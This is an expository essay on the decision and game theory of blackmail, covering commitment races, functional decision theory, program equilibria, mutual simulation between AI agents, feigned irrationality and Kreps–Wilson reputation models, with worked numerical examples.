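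Committing early to the right general principle doesn't settle whether the mayor should pay either. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* supports its single general commitment with an example in which the blackmailer is selective, so it is clear what to commit to. For the mayor, the same commitment recommends refusing if a known policy of refusal would have kept the crime boss away from the hypnotist, and paying if it wouldn't, so the mayor still has to find out whether such a policy would have worked.

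### Do commitments work only on those who yield to them?

Yudkowsky thinks commitment races happen only between agents that act foolishly when they meet an opponent who seems committed. If someone insisted on an unfair share of $10, he would refuse just often enough that the demand gained them nothing, however early they had committed to it. He is also suspicious of any argument that the player who has thought less gets $9 and the one who has thought more gets $1. He expects highly intelligent agents to find a better way to play.

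Wei Dai, who developed one of the theories FDT builds on, is less sure that a good solution exists even in principle. He has worked on the problem on and off since 2009 and says others got stuck in roughly the same place he did. In his view, Yudkowsky has described what he would do in one game, and Dai doesn't know how to turn that into a general decision theory, even an informal one. He finds it just as plausible that everyone will try to win the races as cleverly as they can, or will mix racing with cooperation. Yudkowsky replied that he also sees a structural problem he can't resolve, and that he had been describing properties a solution should have.

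The blackmailer can use Yudkowsky's argument too. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, Anthony DiGiovanni (2023) considers a player who commits to fair demands and expects everyone else to choose a best response to that policy. But the others may not, since the player doesn't choose a best response to their policies either, for fear of being exploited. They may reason in the same way, decide that most people will comply with a demand that can't be changed, and commit to demanding more.

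A clash leaves both sides worse off than some agreement would have, but either side may have had good reason to risk it. In the running example, an indiscriminate blackmailer who believes that 90% of targets will yield expects to gain 20 × 0.9 − 1 × 0.1 = 17.9 from each threat. When a target refuses, the blackmailer loses 1 and regrets that threat, but does not regret the policy of threatening everyone.

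It also doesn't help for both sides to be "updateless", which means choosing the policy that would have looked best before they learned certain facts. DiGiovanni accepts that being updateless can prevent careless commitments, because an agent can do what a wiser version of its past self would have committed to. But if both sides ignore what they learn about each other's demands, they are back to playing Chicken without seeing each other, and each will drive straight on if it is confident enough that the other will swerve.

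DiGiovanni grants that fair demands would win out if nearly all capable agents reasoned alike and knew it. But two agents can share a decision theory and still differ in how they model a situation or in what evidence they find most convincing. They may also gain the power to do serious harm before they become good at bargaining. DiGiovanni expects smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict most of the time, but doesn't think the argument from rationality shows that they will.

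This criticism of Yudkowsky's argument seems right. A policy of not yielding removes a blackmailer's reason to commit against you only if the blackmailer considers that policy, and a blackmailer who commits early does so to avoid considering it.

### Does anything favour the refuser?

The two sides may have matching arguments, but they can have different amounts to lose. A blackmailer loses something by carrying out a threat, but loses nothing by committing to one if the target pays. The target likewise loses nothing by committing to refuse if no threat comes. The difference therefore lies in what each side loses when neither gives way. In the running example, the blackmailer then loses 1 and the target loses 100, which strongly favours the blackmailer. The Baron and the Countess lose 100 each. In Mechanical Blackmail, the blackmailer stands to lose a thousand times what she could gain, so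 she would be very reluctant to ignore the prediction.

A better reason to expect refusers to do well is that indiscriminate blackmailers do badly against each other. Two parties can usually settle if their demands are fair, but not if each demands nearly everything. Kokotajlo adds that bullying is worthwhile only if most other agents are cowards. If many of them have some defence against exploitation, bullies waste resources on fights, and the others may combine against them. DiGiovanni also expects hawkish demands to be uncommon for this reason, though some agents may have goals or beliefs that make the risk seem worthwhile.

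Yudkowsky has offered another asymmetry, which *Game theory of “Nuclear Prisoner’s Dilemma”* (2025) quotes and disputes. In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. The nuclear version adds a third option, Nuke, which gives both players −100 if either chooses it. An extortionist can threaten to choose Nuke unless the other player cooperates, and then defect against them. Armstrong had described this tactic in *Blackmail, Nukes and the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a sequel to the story of the affair, where the Baron uses it with great success.

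But nobody would threaten a rock, because a rock can't cooperate. A player would adopt the extortionist's rule only if it expected some other player to respond to it. Yudkowsky concludes that a rational agent should do at least as well as a rock. It benefits from being able to respond to offers that help both sides, but not from being able to respond to threats. He allows one exception, for an opponent who wants to punish particular ways of making decisions and will accept a loss to do so.

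### Making an example of the refusers

The 2025 post replies that an extortionist can have a good reason to nuke a rock. If rocks were safe, every victim would do better to become one, so the extortionist nukes the occasional rock to show the others that becoming one wouldn't help. The extortionist punishes refusers to protect its income from everyone else, which makes it different from the spiteful opponent Yudkowsky had in mind.

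In the running example, the blackmailer loses 1 by punishing a refuser and gains 20 from each target that pays. Punishing refusers is therefore worthwhile if every 20 punishments keep more than one target paying who would otherwise refuse. If the Baron had other victims like the Countess, he would lose 100 from each exposure and gain 10 from each payer, so each exposure would have to keep more than ten people paying.

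The strategy fails if every target refuses, because the blackmailer would lose 1 on each and gain nothing. The targets would therefore all be better off if they agreed to refuse, but each would rather let others do it. A lone refuser loses 100, and most of the benefit goes to people who will never face the blackmailer because somebody else refused.

FDT can help only partly, because an FDT agent's choice determines only the choices of agents who share its decision procedure. If such agents made up more than 20/21 of all targets, their refusal would make threatening everyone unprofitable. If they made up half, a blackmailer who threatened all the targets would still profit from the other half, and each FDT agent would lose 100. An FDT agent who knew that this blackmailer would punish refusers anyway would pay.

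A commenter on the 2025 post tried to work out how common such blackmailers must be before yielding is the better policy. The calculation separates extortionists who adopted the tactic to exploit others from "natural" ones, whom some odd process of evolution or learning happened to produce. It assumes that the deliberate kind predict their opponent perfectly and cooperate with anyone who would resist. If a fraction *x* of opponents are natural extortionists, someone who resists gets −100 from them and 10 from everyone else. Someone who always yields gets 2. Resisting is better when

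−100*x* + 10(1 − *x*) > 2, that is, when *x* < 4/55, or about 7.3%.

The commenter doubted that natural extortionists would be that common. With the running example's payoffs, the limit is again 10%.

The calculation is limited because it assumes that everyone who chose to become an extortionist would have been deterred. Someone asked in reply about extortionists who never considered your way of making decisions. They might expect almost everyone to give in and accept an occasional disaster with a rock. The commenter answered that what matters is how much your way of deciding influenced theirs. By that standard, these extortionists belong with the natural ones even though they adopted the tactic for profit, and the two groups together could easily exceed 7.3%. If extortionists also hide how they became extortionists, a target may have to rely mostly on a guess about how many of them there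 are.

Another commenter proposed a "Prudent Extorter", who extorts from those who would yield, cooperates with those who would resist but are willing to cooperate, and defects against everyone else. Prudent Extorters can cooperate with one another and never attack a target that can't give in, such as a rock, so they avoid losses that indiscriminate extorters suffer. The size of this advantage again depends on how much a blackmailer loses when a threat fails. It would be large if failed threats led to nuclear exchanges. In the running example, prudence saves 1 for each refuser, so an indiscriminate blackmailer who frightens even a few more targets into paying will do better.

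## What happens when each side simulates the other?

A blackmailer who simulates the target and a target who simulates the blackmailer may never reach a decision. Suppose the mayor and the crime boss from the hypnotist story each leave the matter to a computer program, and each program can read and run the other. The crime boss wants to threaten only a mayor who will pay, and the mayor wants to pay only if a threat is coming. They write:

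- Program C, for the crime boss: run M. If M answers "pay", threaten. If M answers "refuse", make no threat.
- Program M, for the mayor: run C. If C answers "threaten", pay. If C answers "no threat", refuse.

M's answer is a policy, so "pay" means the mayor will pay if a threat comes. C has to run M to learn M's answer, but M starts by running C, which starts by running M again, and so on. Neither program ever finishes, or "halts", so neither gives an answer.

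Two different pairs of answers fit the instructions, so a faster computer would not help. Either C threatens and M pays, or C makes no threat and M refuses. In both cases, each program has responded correctly to the other. These pairs are the two main equilibria of the running example. To make the programs halt, the mayor and the crime boss must add something to them, and what they add may determine which pair of answers the programs give.

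### Reading the other program without running it

In *Program Equilibrium*, Tennenholtz (2004) avoided the regress by letting programs compare their texts. Each player submits a program that can read all the others and then chooses that player's move. The programs form a program equilibrium if no player could do better by submitting a different one. Tennenholtz allowed only programs without loops, which always halt. In *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, Fortnow (2008) later allowed programs of any kind but reduced the players' payoffs more the longer the computation took.

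Tennenholtz's main example is a program for the prisoner's dilemma that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and otherwise defects. If both players submit this program, both cooperate. If one player submits anything else, the other player's program defects, so neither has a reason to change. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium, which it is not in the ordinary game.

Tennenholtz also proved a general result of the kind game theorists call a folk theorem. A player's floor is the lowest payoff the others can hold them to when that player responds as well as possible. A program equilibrium can produce any outcome that the players could reach by choosing their moves independently, perhaps at random, as long as each player gets at least their floor. To reach such an outcome, the players all submit the same program. If one player submits a different program, the others hold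 that player to their floor.

In the running example, the blackmailer can install the device whatever the target does. The target's best response is then to pay, so its floor is −10. The target can likewise refuse whatever the blackmailer does. The blackmailer's best response is then to make no threat, so its floor is 0. If the blackmailer makes no threat, both parties get 0. If it makes a threat and the target pays, the blackmailer gets 20 and the target gets −10. Both outcomes meet Tennenholtz's condition, though each leaves one party exactly at its floor.

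A program for the peaceful outcome would have two instructions:

- If the other program is identical to this one, make no threat (as the blackmailer) or refuse (as the target).
- If the other program is different, threaten (as the blackmailer) or refuse (as the target).

To produce a paid threat instead, one need only change the first instruction to "threaten" and "pay".

Comparing texts is fragile. The computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld told Filan (2026), in *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, that an extra space, or the same rule in different words, would break the arrangement. The players would then lose the benefits of cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, and could lose much more in the blackmail game. If both parties want peace and submit the program above, but one types an extra space, each program will find that the other is different. The blackmailer then threatens, the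 target refuses, and the device releases the files.

The parties can have peace without this risk. A program that never threatens and one that always refuses are in equilibrium even if neither reads the other's code. However, a program that always threatens and one that always pays are also in equilibrium.

### Stopping at random

In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) proposed a fix that keeps the simulations. With a small probability ε, the program plays a default move without simulating its opponent. Otherwise, it simulates the opponent and responds to the resulting move. Oesterheld calls such programs grounded. In the prisoner's dilemma, the default is to cooperate and the response is to copy the other program's move. This resembles tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

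*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses payoffs of 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 4 for defecting against a cooperator. A player who defects against the grounded program gets 4 with probability ε and 1 otherwise, for an average of 1 + 3ε. Cooperating gives 3, so defecting gains nothing as long as ε is at most 2/3. The program responds to what its opponent does, so an extra space in the opponent's code makes no difference.

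C and M can be grounded in the same way. Let ε be 1%, and let the defaults be "no threat" for C and "refuse" for M. One run might go as follows:

1. C draws a random number, which does not tell it to stop, so it runs M.
2. M does not stop either, so it runs a second copy of C.
3. The second copy of C stops and gives its default answer, "no threat".
4. M receives this answer and returns "refuse".
5. The original C receives "refuse" and makes no threat.

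Most runs go much deeper, with 99 simulations on average, but they all end the same way. If the defaults were "threaten" and "pay", every run would end with a threat and a payment.

Suppose each side writes the default that suits it, "threaten" for C and "refuse" for M. The result then depends on which program happens to stop first. If a copy of C stops, the answers passed up the chain are "threaten" and "pay". If a copy of M stops, they are "refuse" and "no threat". Because the two real programs run separate chains of simulations with separate random numbers, C threatens about half the time and M independently refuses about half the time. In about a quarter of cases, C threatens, M refuses and the files are released. The mayor loses about 28 on average, nearly three times as much as by always paying.

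Oesterheld told Filan about a similar failure. Two players each run a simulation to decide whether to punish a third. One sees the third player cheat and the other doesn't, so only the first punishes, an outcome neither had seen in a simulation.

Even when the defaults match, C and M are not in equilibrium. With the peaceful defaults, the crime boss could replace C with a program that always threatens. M would predict the threat and pay, except in the 1% of cases when it stopped at once and refused, so the crime boss would get 20 × 0.99 − 0.01 = 19.79 on average instead of 0. With the defaults "threaten" and "pay", the mayor could replace M with a program that always refuses. C would then threaten only when it stopped at once, and the mayor would lose 1 on average instead of 10. As in a commitment race, either side can gain by no longer simulating the other, because the other side's program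 will adapt.

The prisoner's dilemma is different because a program that copies defection punishes it, whereas M rewards threats by paying. To discourage threats, M would have to refuse when it predicts one. Since it already refuses when it predicts no threat, it would then always refuse and have no need to simulate C. The peaceful equilibrium can include a blackmailer who simulates the target, but the target gains nothing by simulating the blackmailer.

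### Proving instead of running

A program can also reason about its opponent without running it. One program in Oesterheld's note searches for a proof that its opponent will cooperate, and cooperates if it finds one. Two copies of this program avoid the regress and cooperate, even though each has to reason about the other's search. This follows from Löb's theorem in logic, by which a formal system that can prove "if P is provable, then P is true" can also prove P.

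Let P be "both programs cooperate". If P were provable, each program would find a proof that the other cooperates and would therefore cooperate, so P would be true. The system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can also prove P, and both programs cooperate. This also works if the programs search only for proofs up to some fixed, sufficiently large length.

This logic can lead to bad outcomes as easily as good ones. Oesterheld explained to Filan that "cooperate" is only a label here, and two programs that looked for proofs of defection in the same way would both defect. In the blackmail game, if C threatens when it can prove that M pays, and M pays when it can prove that C threatens, Löb's theorem implies that C threatens and M pays. If C instead holds back when it can prove that M refuses, and M refuses when it can prove that C holds back, the theorem implies that C holds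 back and M refuses. The answer that the programs try to prove first has the same effect as the default move in a grounded program.

The forum post *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner's dilemma* extends proof-based programs to games where the players have different moves, as they do in blackmail. Each program then needs information about which position it is playing.

Oesterheld proved that grounded and proof-based programs cooperate with each other in the prisoner's dilemma, so the players don't need to use the same method. This is reassuring when both players want the same outcome, but a blackmailer and a target want different ones.

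### Which outcomes can simulation sustain?

The grounded programs from 2018 respond only to the opponent's last move, and they work badly with more than two players. A blackmailer with two targets would have to simulate both, and each simulated target would have to simulate two others, so new simulations would start faster than existing ones finished.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this by giving all the programs the same list of random numbers between 0 and 1. If the first number is below ε, a program plays its opening move. Otherwise it runs every program, including itself, on shorter versions of the list: one without the first number, one without the first two, and so on until the list starts with a number below ε. All the simulations stop at that number, so the process ends. Each shorter list serves as an earlier round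 of a repeated game, and the program can respond to everything that happened in those rounds. The average running time may still be infinite unless the programs store and reuse their results.

With shared random numbers, these programs can sustain any outcome the players could reach by coordinating their moves, as long as every player gets strictly more than their floor. Tennenholtz required only that no player get less than their floor. The difference matters for blackmail because the peaceful outcome and the one where the target pays after a threat each leave one party exactly at its floor.

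If the programs have only private random numbers, they can sustain fewer outcomes. Cooper and colleagues give an example with three pirates who each get 10 gold pieces by cooperating. One pirate secretly cheats at random, three times in four. The other two each simulate the cheater with their own random numbers, but the cheater's program can make all the simulations that one pirate runs give the same result. Each of the two therefore has at least a one in four chance of seeing no cheating and so cooperating, whatever the cheater really does and whatever the other one sees. Because they can't coordinate their punishment, the cheater gets more than 10 gold pieces on average.

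The same thing can happen with only two players. Suppose the arrangement is that the blackmailer threatens one time in ten and the target always pays, for average payoffs of 2 and −1. They can sustain this with shared random numbers. With private ones, the blackmailer can submit a program that threatens for certain 40% of the time and otherwise threatens one time in ten. The target's simulations detect the cheating at most 40% of the time, and detection doesn't depend on whether the blackmailer is really cheating on that occasion. The blackmailer threatens 46% of the time and the target refuses at most 40% of those threats, so the blackmailer averages at least 0.46 × (20 × 0.6 − 0.4), or about 5.3. By the condition that Cooper and colleagues derive, their programs can sustain an arrangement of this kind only if the blackmailer never threatens or threatens at least about 49% of the time.

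### Watching one simulation together

Private random numbers cause a problem because the parties see different simulations. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) consider two AI agents who watch the same simulation. A device simulates the agents playing the game and shows the simulation to both of them before they act.

A single simulation doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma. Agents who have just watched it know they are real and nobody will respond to what they do next, so they defect. In the recursive version, the simulated agents first watch a simulation too, and so do the agents inside that one. Each time, there is a small chance, say 1%, that the device won't run another layer, so the process eventually ends. Only the real agents' moves affect anyone's payoff, and the simulated agents also care only about what happens in reality.

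An agent in this game can see how many layers lie below it but not how many lie above. If the device runs another layer 99% of the time, the agent's chance of being real is 1%, however many layers it has seen. Defecting is profitable only if the agent is real, because if it is simulated, the agents above will see the defection and can respond to it. The two agents can therefore sustain cooperation if each defects only after seeing the other defect in a layer below.

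Kovařík and colleagues prove that the setup is equivalent to a repeated game, in which the deepest simulation corresponds to the first round and reality to the last. Let *p* be the probability that the device runs another layer. The chance that exactly *k* layers lie below the real agents is then (1 − *p*)*p*^*k*. In a repeated game that continues after each round with probability *p*, the players reach round *k* + 1 with probability *p*^*k*. Multiplying the payoffs by 1 − *p* puts them on the same scale as a single game and gives that round a weight of (1 − *p*)*p*^*k*, which matches the chance of *k* layers. The same strategies therefore give the same average payoffs in both settings.

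The folk theorem for repeated games then also applies. If *p* is close enough to 1, recursive joint simulation can sustain any feasible outcome that gives each player strictly more than their floor. The table applies the conditions of these theorems to the blackmail game.

| What the parties do | Blackmailer | Target | Both at or above their floor? | Both above their floor? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
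| No threat, and the target would refuse one | 0 | 0 | Yes | No |
| Always a threat, and the target pays | 20 | −10 | Yes | No |
| A threat one time in ten, and the target pays | 2 | −1 | Yes | Yes |
| A threat one time in ten, and the target refuses half the time | 0.95 | −5.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Always a threat, and the target refuses | −1 | −100 | No | No |

Tennenholtz's theorem covers the first four rows, and the two theorems from 2024 cover only the third and fourth. The peaceful outcome and the outcome where the threat is always made and paid are still equilibria under joint simulation, for a simpler reason. Each is an equilibrium of the original game, so the agents can play it in every layer and ignore what they have seen.

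They can also switch between the two. Suppose that when the number of layers below them is divisible by ten, the blackmailer threatens and the target pays. In every other layer, the blackmailer makes no threat and the target would refuse one. The payoffs are then close to those in the third row, and neither agent needs to punish the other, because each plays a best response in every layer. Kovařík and colleagues warn of a similar arrangement in the prisoner's dilemma, where one agent lets the other exploit it at every tenth layer.

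In the fourth row, the blackmailer releases the files 5% of the time. Both parties would prefer the third row, but the fourth is also sustainable because each would do even worse if the other held it to its floor. Oesterheld told Filan that game theorists often see folk theorems as good news, but that he has mixed feelings because the theorems allow so many bad outcomes.

Mutual simulation therefore lets a target sustain a policy of refusal, but it doesn't ensure that the target will refuse. In the prisoner's dilemma, it makes possible an outcome that both players prefer to the old equilibrium. In blackmail, no outcome is better for both parties than peace, where the target already gets its maximum of 0, or than a paid threat, where the blackmailer already gets its maximum of 20. The parties could already reach either outcome without simulating each other, and they still disagree about which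 to aim for.

### What could select an outcome?

A default can select an outcome if both sides accept it. But a blackmailer has no reason to make "no threat" its program's default when "threaten" might earn it 20. If each side chooses the default that suits it, the blackmailer may end up releasing the files.

The parties might instead treat the situation before the simulations as the default. Kovařík and colleagues expect joint simulation to be voluntary, since each agent must first hand its decision to something that the device can simulate. They infer that the players will agree to it only if it leaves all of them better off than they would otherwise be. In blackmail, this preserves whatever was already happening, because a target whom nobody threatens gains nothing by agreeing, and neither does a blackmailer who already collects 20. A target can therefore decline to be simulated, but doing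 so returns it to the original game, which has the same two equilibria.

Symmetry helps in games where the players have the same choices. Cooper and colleagues point out that cooperation is the only symmetric outcome in the pirates' game for which no alternative is better for everyone. The blackmail game isn't symmetric, because only one party has the other's secrets. One could restore the symmetry by asking which rule people would choose if they didn't yet know which party they would be. If a payment only moves money from one person to another, paying gains people nothing on average, and any cost of making threats is a reason to prefer refusal. The running example can't settle which rule they would choose, because the two parties' payoffs are on separate scales and can't be compared. And a crime boss who already knows which party he is may not care what he would have chosen before he knew.

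Another suggestion is to let the players learn less about each other. Oesterheld told Filan that this may leave fewer equilibria, and that in some results only good equilibria remain when each player learns only how similar the other's program is to its own. In blackmail, though, the peaceful outcome and the one in which the target pays are both equilibria even when the programs learn nothing about each other, so hiding information can remove only the equilibria between them.

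That leaves shared norms, where the mathematics is little help. When Oesterheld appeared on the podcast AXRP (2023), the interviewer complained that game theory predicts little when a game has several equilibria, and that it ignores options that stand out to everyone, often called Schelling points. Refusal might stand out because there is only one way to pay nothing, whereas a payment could be any amount up to 100, but if the blackmailer names a figure, that figure stands out too.

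A norm is more likely to work if people can see that it governs how an organisation decides. Oesterheld compares a government's rule that it does not negotiate with terrorists to a line in its source code. Blackmailers who can read the rule, and who believe that officials will follow it even when doing so is harmful, have reason not to threaten that government. But a gang may have an equally public rule of carrying out every threat it makes, and the folk theorems don't determine which side will give way.

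## What changes when one party is irrational?

If a target has a rule against paying and a gang has a rule against backing down, the party that cares less about the consequences may win by refusing to adjust. A party is irrational here if its behaviour does not follow its own payoffs. A target might refuse to pay when paying would be better for it, or a blackmailer might carry out threats that it could have known would fail. Irrationality can protect a target or enrich a blackmailer, but it works differently in the two cases.

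A stubborn target refuses every demand, perhaps out of temper or because it never grasps how bad the damage would be. Like Schwarz's proud target, it keeps selective blackmailers away without following any decision theory. It need not know that anyone considered blackmailing it, but it must be predictable. In the running example, a refusal rate of 20/21 deters the blackmailer. An erratic target that refuses only half the time does not, because the blackmailer expects to gain 20 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 9.5 by threatening it.

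An erratic blackmailer does much better, because the target is better off paying even if the blackmailer carries out only slightly more than 10% of threats. Seeming irrational therefore belongs on Ellsberg's list of techniques for blackmailers, but a target who wants to use irrationality has to seem reliably stubborn.

The case for refusing blackmail fails when the blackmailer makes threats regardless of whether the target would pay. Such a blackmailer may enjoy punishing people, or may assume that everyone would pay because they would, and lash out when someone doesn't. A target who is sure of facing such a person should pay, even according to functional decision theory (FDT), because a policy of refusing would not prevent the threat.

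### How many indiscriminate blackmailers are too many?

Usually the target can't tell which sort of blackmailer it faces. Let *s* be the share who are indiscriminate, and let *e* be the probability that a selective one misreads a refuser as a payer. Suppose they all use the automatic device, so that a refusal always ends in execution. A target who always refuses then receives a threat with probability *s* + (1 − *s*)*e* and loses 100 each time. A target who always pays loses 10 every time, on the assumption that every blackmailer threatens a known payer. Refusing is the better policy when

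100(*s* + (1 − *s*)*e*) < 10, that is, when *s* + (1 − *s*)*e* < 0.1.

Indiscriminate blackmailers and mistaken ones both count against the same 10% allowance. If 5% of blackmailers are indiscriminate, the others must misread fewer than 5.3% of refusers for refusing to be better than paying. If both figures are 5%, a refuser loses 9.75 per blackmailer and a payer loses 10.

The assumption about payers affects the limit. Suppose selective blackmailers overlook one payer in five, and 5% of blackmailers are indiscriminate. A payer then receives threats from 81% of all blackmailers and loses 8.1 on average, so the limit falls from 10% to 8.1%. But paying may also attract people who would not otherwise have made threats. If no payers are overlooked and each gets one extra demand as a result, a payer loses 20 and the limit rises to 20%. The device matters too. If selective blackmailers would drop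 a threat after a refusal, the target would lose nothing from their mistakes and only *s* would count.

Receiving a threat gives a refuser evidence that the blackmailer is indiscriminate. When *s* and *e* are both 5%, indiscriminate blackmailers make up only one in twenty blackmailers but send about 51% of the threats that reach refusers.

### Pretending to be irrational

A policy of refusing blackmail except when the blackmailer seems irrational rewards anyone who can seem or become irrational. That is a reason to refuse even a blackmailer whom the policy did not deter.

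A small chance that a leader is crazy can lead rational leaders to imitate a crazy one often. *War with Crazy Types* (Acharya and Grillo, 2015) describes a dispute in which Country A can attack or keep the peace. If A attacks, Country B can surrender or retaliate, and if B retaliates, A chooses between an armistice and total war. A rational A would choose the armistice, so B would retaliate against an attack, and A keeps the peace. Now suppose there is a 1% chance that A's leader is crazy and will always attack and always choose total war. If B gets only slightly more from an armistice than from surrender (1.1 against 1), a rational A attacks about 10% of the time, hoping that B will think it is crazy. B retaliates about 91% of the time. War breaks out in about one case in ten, and in more than 90% of those wars both leaders are rational.

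Something similar happens in blackmail when bluffing carries little risk. Suppose that 1% of potential blackmailers are truly indiscriminate, that the rest have no device and would back down if refused, and that the risk of arrest gives anyone who makes a threat an expected loss of 1. In equilibrium, another 9% of potential blackmailers bluff. One threat in ten is then real, which makes the target indifferent between paying and refusing. The target pays one time in twenty, which makes the bluffers indifferent between making a threat and not making one. The target loses an average of 1 per potential blackmailer. It would lose the same amount by always refusing, since nobody would bluff but the indiscriminate 1% would each do 100 in damage. If it could recognise the indiscriminate ones and pay only them, it would lose just 0.1, but the bluffers eliminate that entire saving by imitating them.

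A blackmailer can also seem too mad. CEIBS's *Crazy Like a Fox* notes that a reputation for madness makes political leaders' threats more credible but their promises of peace less so. Let *p* be the chance that the blackmailer will release the files if refused and *m* the chance that they will do so even if paid. Paying is worthwhile only if 10 + 100*m* is less than 100*p*, so *p* must exceed *m* by more than 0.1. A show of madness that raises both by the same amount gives the victim no more reason to pay.

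One reader suggested that the Countess pay only irrational blackmailers whom nobody made irrational on purpose. If she could apply this rule perfectly, blackmailers would gain nothing by imitating the irrational ones. Suppose that out of 1,000 blackmailers, 10 are indiscriminate by nature, 200 would make themselves indiscriminate if it were profitable, and the other 790 are selective and never make mistakes. A target who pays everyone who ignores refusal loses 2,100. A target who refuses everyone loses 1,000, provided the 200 foresee this and don't make themselves indiscriminate. A target who follows the rule perfectly loses only 100.

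The rule's weakness is that the target has to know how a stranger became irrational. Suppose half of the impostors could pass for natural cases. Becoming indiscriminate would then gain each impostor 9.5 on average, so all 200 would do it. The target would lose 100 to the natural cases, 1,000 to the impostors it paid and 10,000 to the impostors it refused, which is far worse than having no exception. To deter impostors, the target must mistake fewer than one in 21 for a natural case.

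Even a truthful history of how a blackmailer became irrational may not settle whether the target should refuse. A crime boss might hire a man who has always been violent and send him to collect. Nobody made the man violent on purpose, but the boss chose him because targets pay people like him. One could extend the rule to cover hiring, but the target would then need to know still more. And if hot-tempered blackmailers get paid while calm ones don't, the calm ones will tend to quit, which raises the share of indiscriminate blackmailers even if nobody planned it.

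### The chain-store paradox

Targets can pretend to be irrational too. A target that expects many threats might refuse the early ones, at a loss, so that later blackmailers will think it stubborn. The question of whether this makes sense for a rational target is a version of the chain-store paradox, which Selten published in 1978.

Local rivals decide, one after another, whether to enter a chain store's market. If a rival enters, the chain can share the market or start a price war that hurts them both. The rival is like a blackmailer, and the chain is like the target. Entering is like making a threat, sharing the market is like paying, and starting a price war is like refusing and suffering the consequences.

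When the chain meets the last rival, it has nobody left to scare, so it will share that market, and the last rival will enter whatever happened before. A fight with the second-last rival would therefore deter nobody, so the chain shares there too. The same reasoning carries back to the first rival, although common sense suggests fighting the early rivals to scare off the rest. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, point out that this is strange, because even after an unbroken series of price wars, the next rival would still be certain that the chain wouldn't fight.

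Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, avoid the paradox by adding a small doubt about the target's type. The target is probably "weak", with ordinary payoffs, but it may be "tough" and would rather fight than give in. The table shows the payoffs when the target is weak, and their values after rescaling the running example so that paying is worth 0 to the target and refusing is worth −1.

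| What happens | Blackmailer | Weak target | Running example, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No threat | 0 | *a* | 0, 1/9 |
| Threat, and the target pays | *b* | 0 | 20/21, 0 |
| Threat, and the target refuses | *b* − 1 | −1 | −1/21, −1 |

Here *b* lies between 0 and 1, and *a* is greater than 1. Let *p* be the probability that the target is tough, given what it has done so far. The last blackmailer expects a weak target to pay, so a threat is worth *b* − *p* on average. The blackmailer therefore makes the threat if *p* is below *b*.

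With two encounters left, a weak target has a reason to refuse some of the time, because refusing makes it look tougher. If its reputation is too low to deter the last blackmailer, it refuses just often enough that a refusal raises *p* to *b*. By Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, the overall chance of refusal must then be *p*/*b*. The blackmailer threatens if this chance is below *b*, that is, if *p* is below *b*². With *n* encounters left, the same argument gives a threshold of *b*ⁿ, so the target needs less reputation when more encounters remain.

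In Kreps and Wilson's example, *b* is 1/2 and the target has a 1/10 chance of being tough. The thresholds for one, two, three and four remaining encounters are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. Since 1/10 is above 1/16 but below 1/8, challengers stay out until three encounters remain. Then:

1. The third-last blackmailer makes a threat. A tough target refuses, and a weak one refuses a third of the time, so the overall chance of refusal is 40%.
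2. If the target pays, everyone knows that it is weak, and the last two blackmailers threaten it and collect.
3. If it refuses, the chance that it is tough rises to 0.1/0.4, or 1/4. The second-last blackmailer is now exactly indifferent and chooses at random.
4. If the second-last blackmailer makes a threat and the target refuses again, the chance rises to 1/2 and the last blackmailer is indifferent. If the second-last blackmailer stays away, the last one makes a threat, and a weak target pays.

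Most targets in this model are rational and would rather pay than refuse in any single encounter. But because a few targets might be stubborn, the rational ones benefit from acting stubborn too. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance that a target is stubborn keeps challengers away while more than ten encounters remain.

Milgrom and Roberts reach a similar result with a different doubt, where rivals suspect that the chain might be following a simple habit, such as always fighting or always sharing. As this suspicion shrinks towards zero, so does the chance that a fight happens, but the chance that a fight would deter the next rival does not. Kreps and Wilson add that deterrence can work even if all the blackmailers know that the target is weak, as long as each is unsure whether the others know.

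The result requires later blackmailers to see how the target responded to earlier threats. In the example with *b* = 1/2, a weak target is willing to refuse the early threats only if paying would push its reputation below 1/16. When the blackmail is over a secret, the payment is usually secret too. A target who can pay without anyone finding out keeps its reputation and has much less reason to refuse.

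### When one refusal costs more than one threat

Kreps and Wilson's condition that *a* is above 1 means that the gain from keeping one challenger away exceeds the loss from one fight. In the running example, *a* is only 1/9, because the target loses 90 more by refusing than by paying and saves 10 by escaping a threat. Refusing for the sake of reputation is therefore worthwhile only if it keeps away more than nine later blackmailers.

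The three-encounter result therefore cannot be applied to the running example just by changing the numbers. Kreps and Wilson remark that when *a* is below 1, challengers still stay out if enough encounters remain, because the target would be sure to refuse. Play near the end is more complicated, because a blackmailer must consider what happened in the last *j* rounds as well as the target's current reputation. Here *j* is the smallest whole number for which *j* × *a* is greater than 1, which is 10 in the running example.

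Their reasoning still gives a rough idea of how many encounters are enough. A blackmailer in the running example makes a threat only if the chance of refusal is at most 20/21, so each refusal must multiply the target's reputation by at least 21/20. If the target starts with a 1/10 chance of being tough, at most 47 blackmailers can test it before its reputation deters the rest. Refusing 47 times costs an extra 4,230, which the target recovers by deterring 423 others. So with more than 470 encounters to come, even a weak target would certainly refuse, and no blackmailer would test it. The true number may be lower. Few individuals will ever face hundreds of blackmailers, but a bank or a government might.

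A target can also lose its reputation for toughness between encounters. In *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals*, Dilmé and Kolb (2026) add a public signal after each encounter that gives some independent information about whether the target is really tough. In a blackmail case, the signal might come from a former colleague who talks. If the target is weak, these signals will tend to expose it eventually, however firmly it has refused. Dilmé and Kolb prove that a long series of encounters still deters every early challenger if fighting does the target little enough harm, but not if the harm exceeds a certain threshold. Above that threshold, a target who starts with a poor reputation faces challenges from the start, however many encounters lie ahead.

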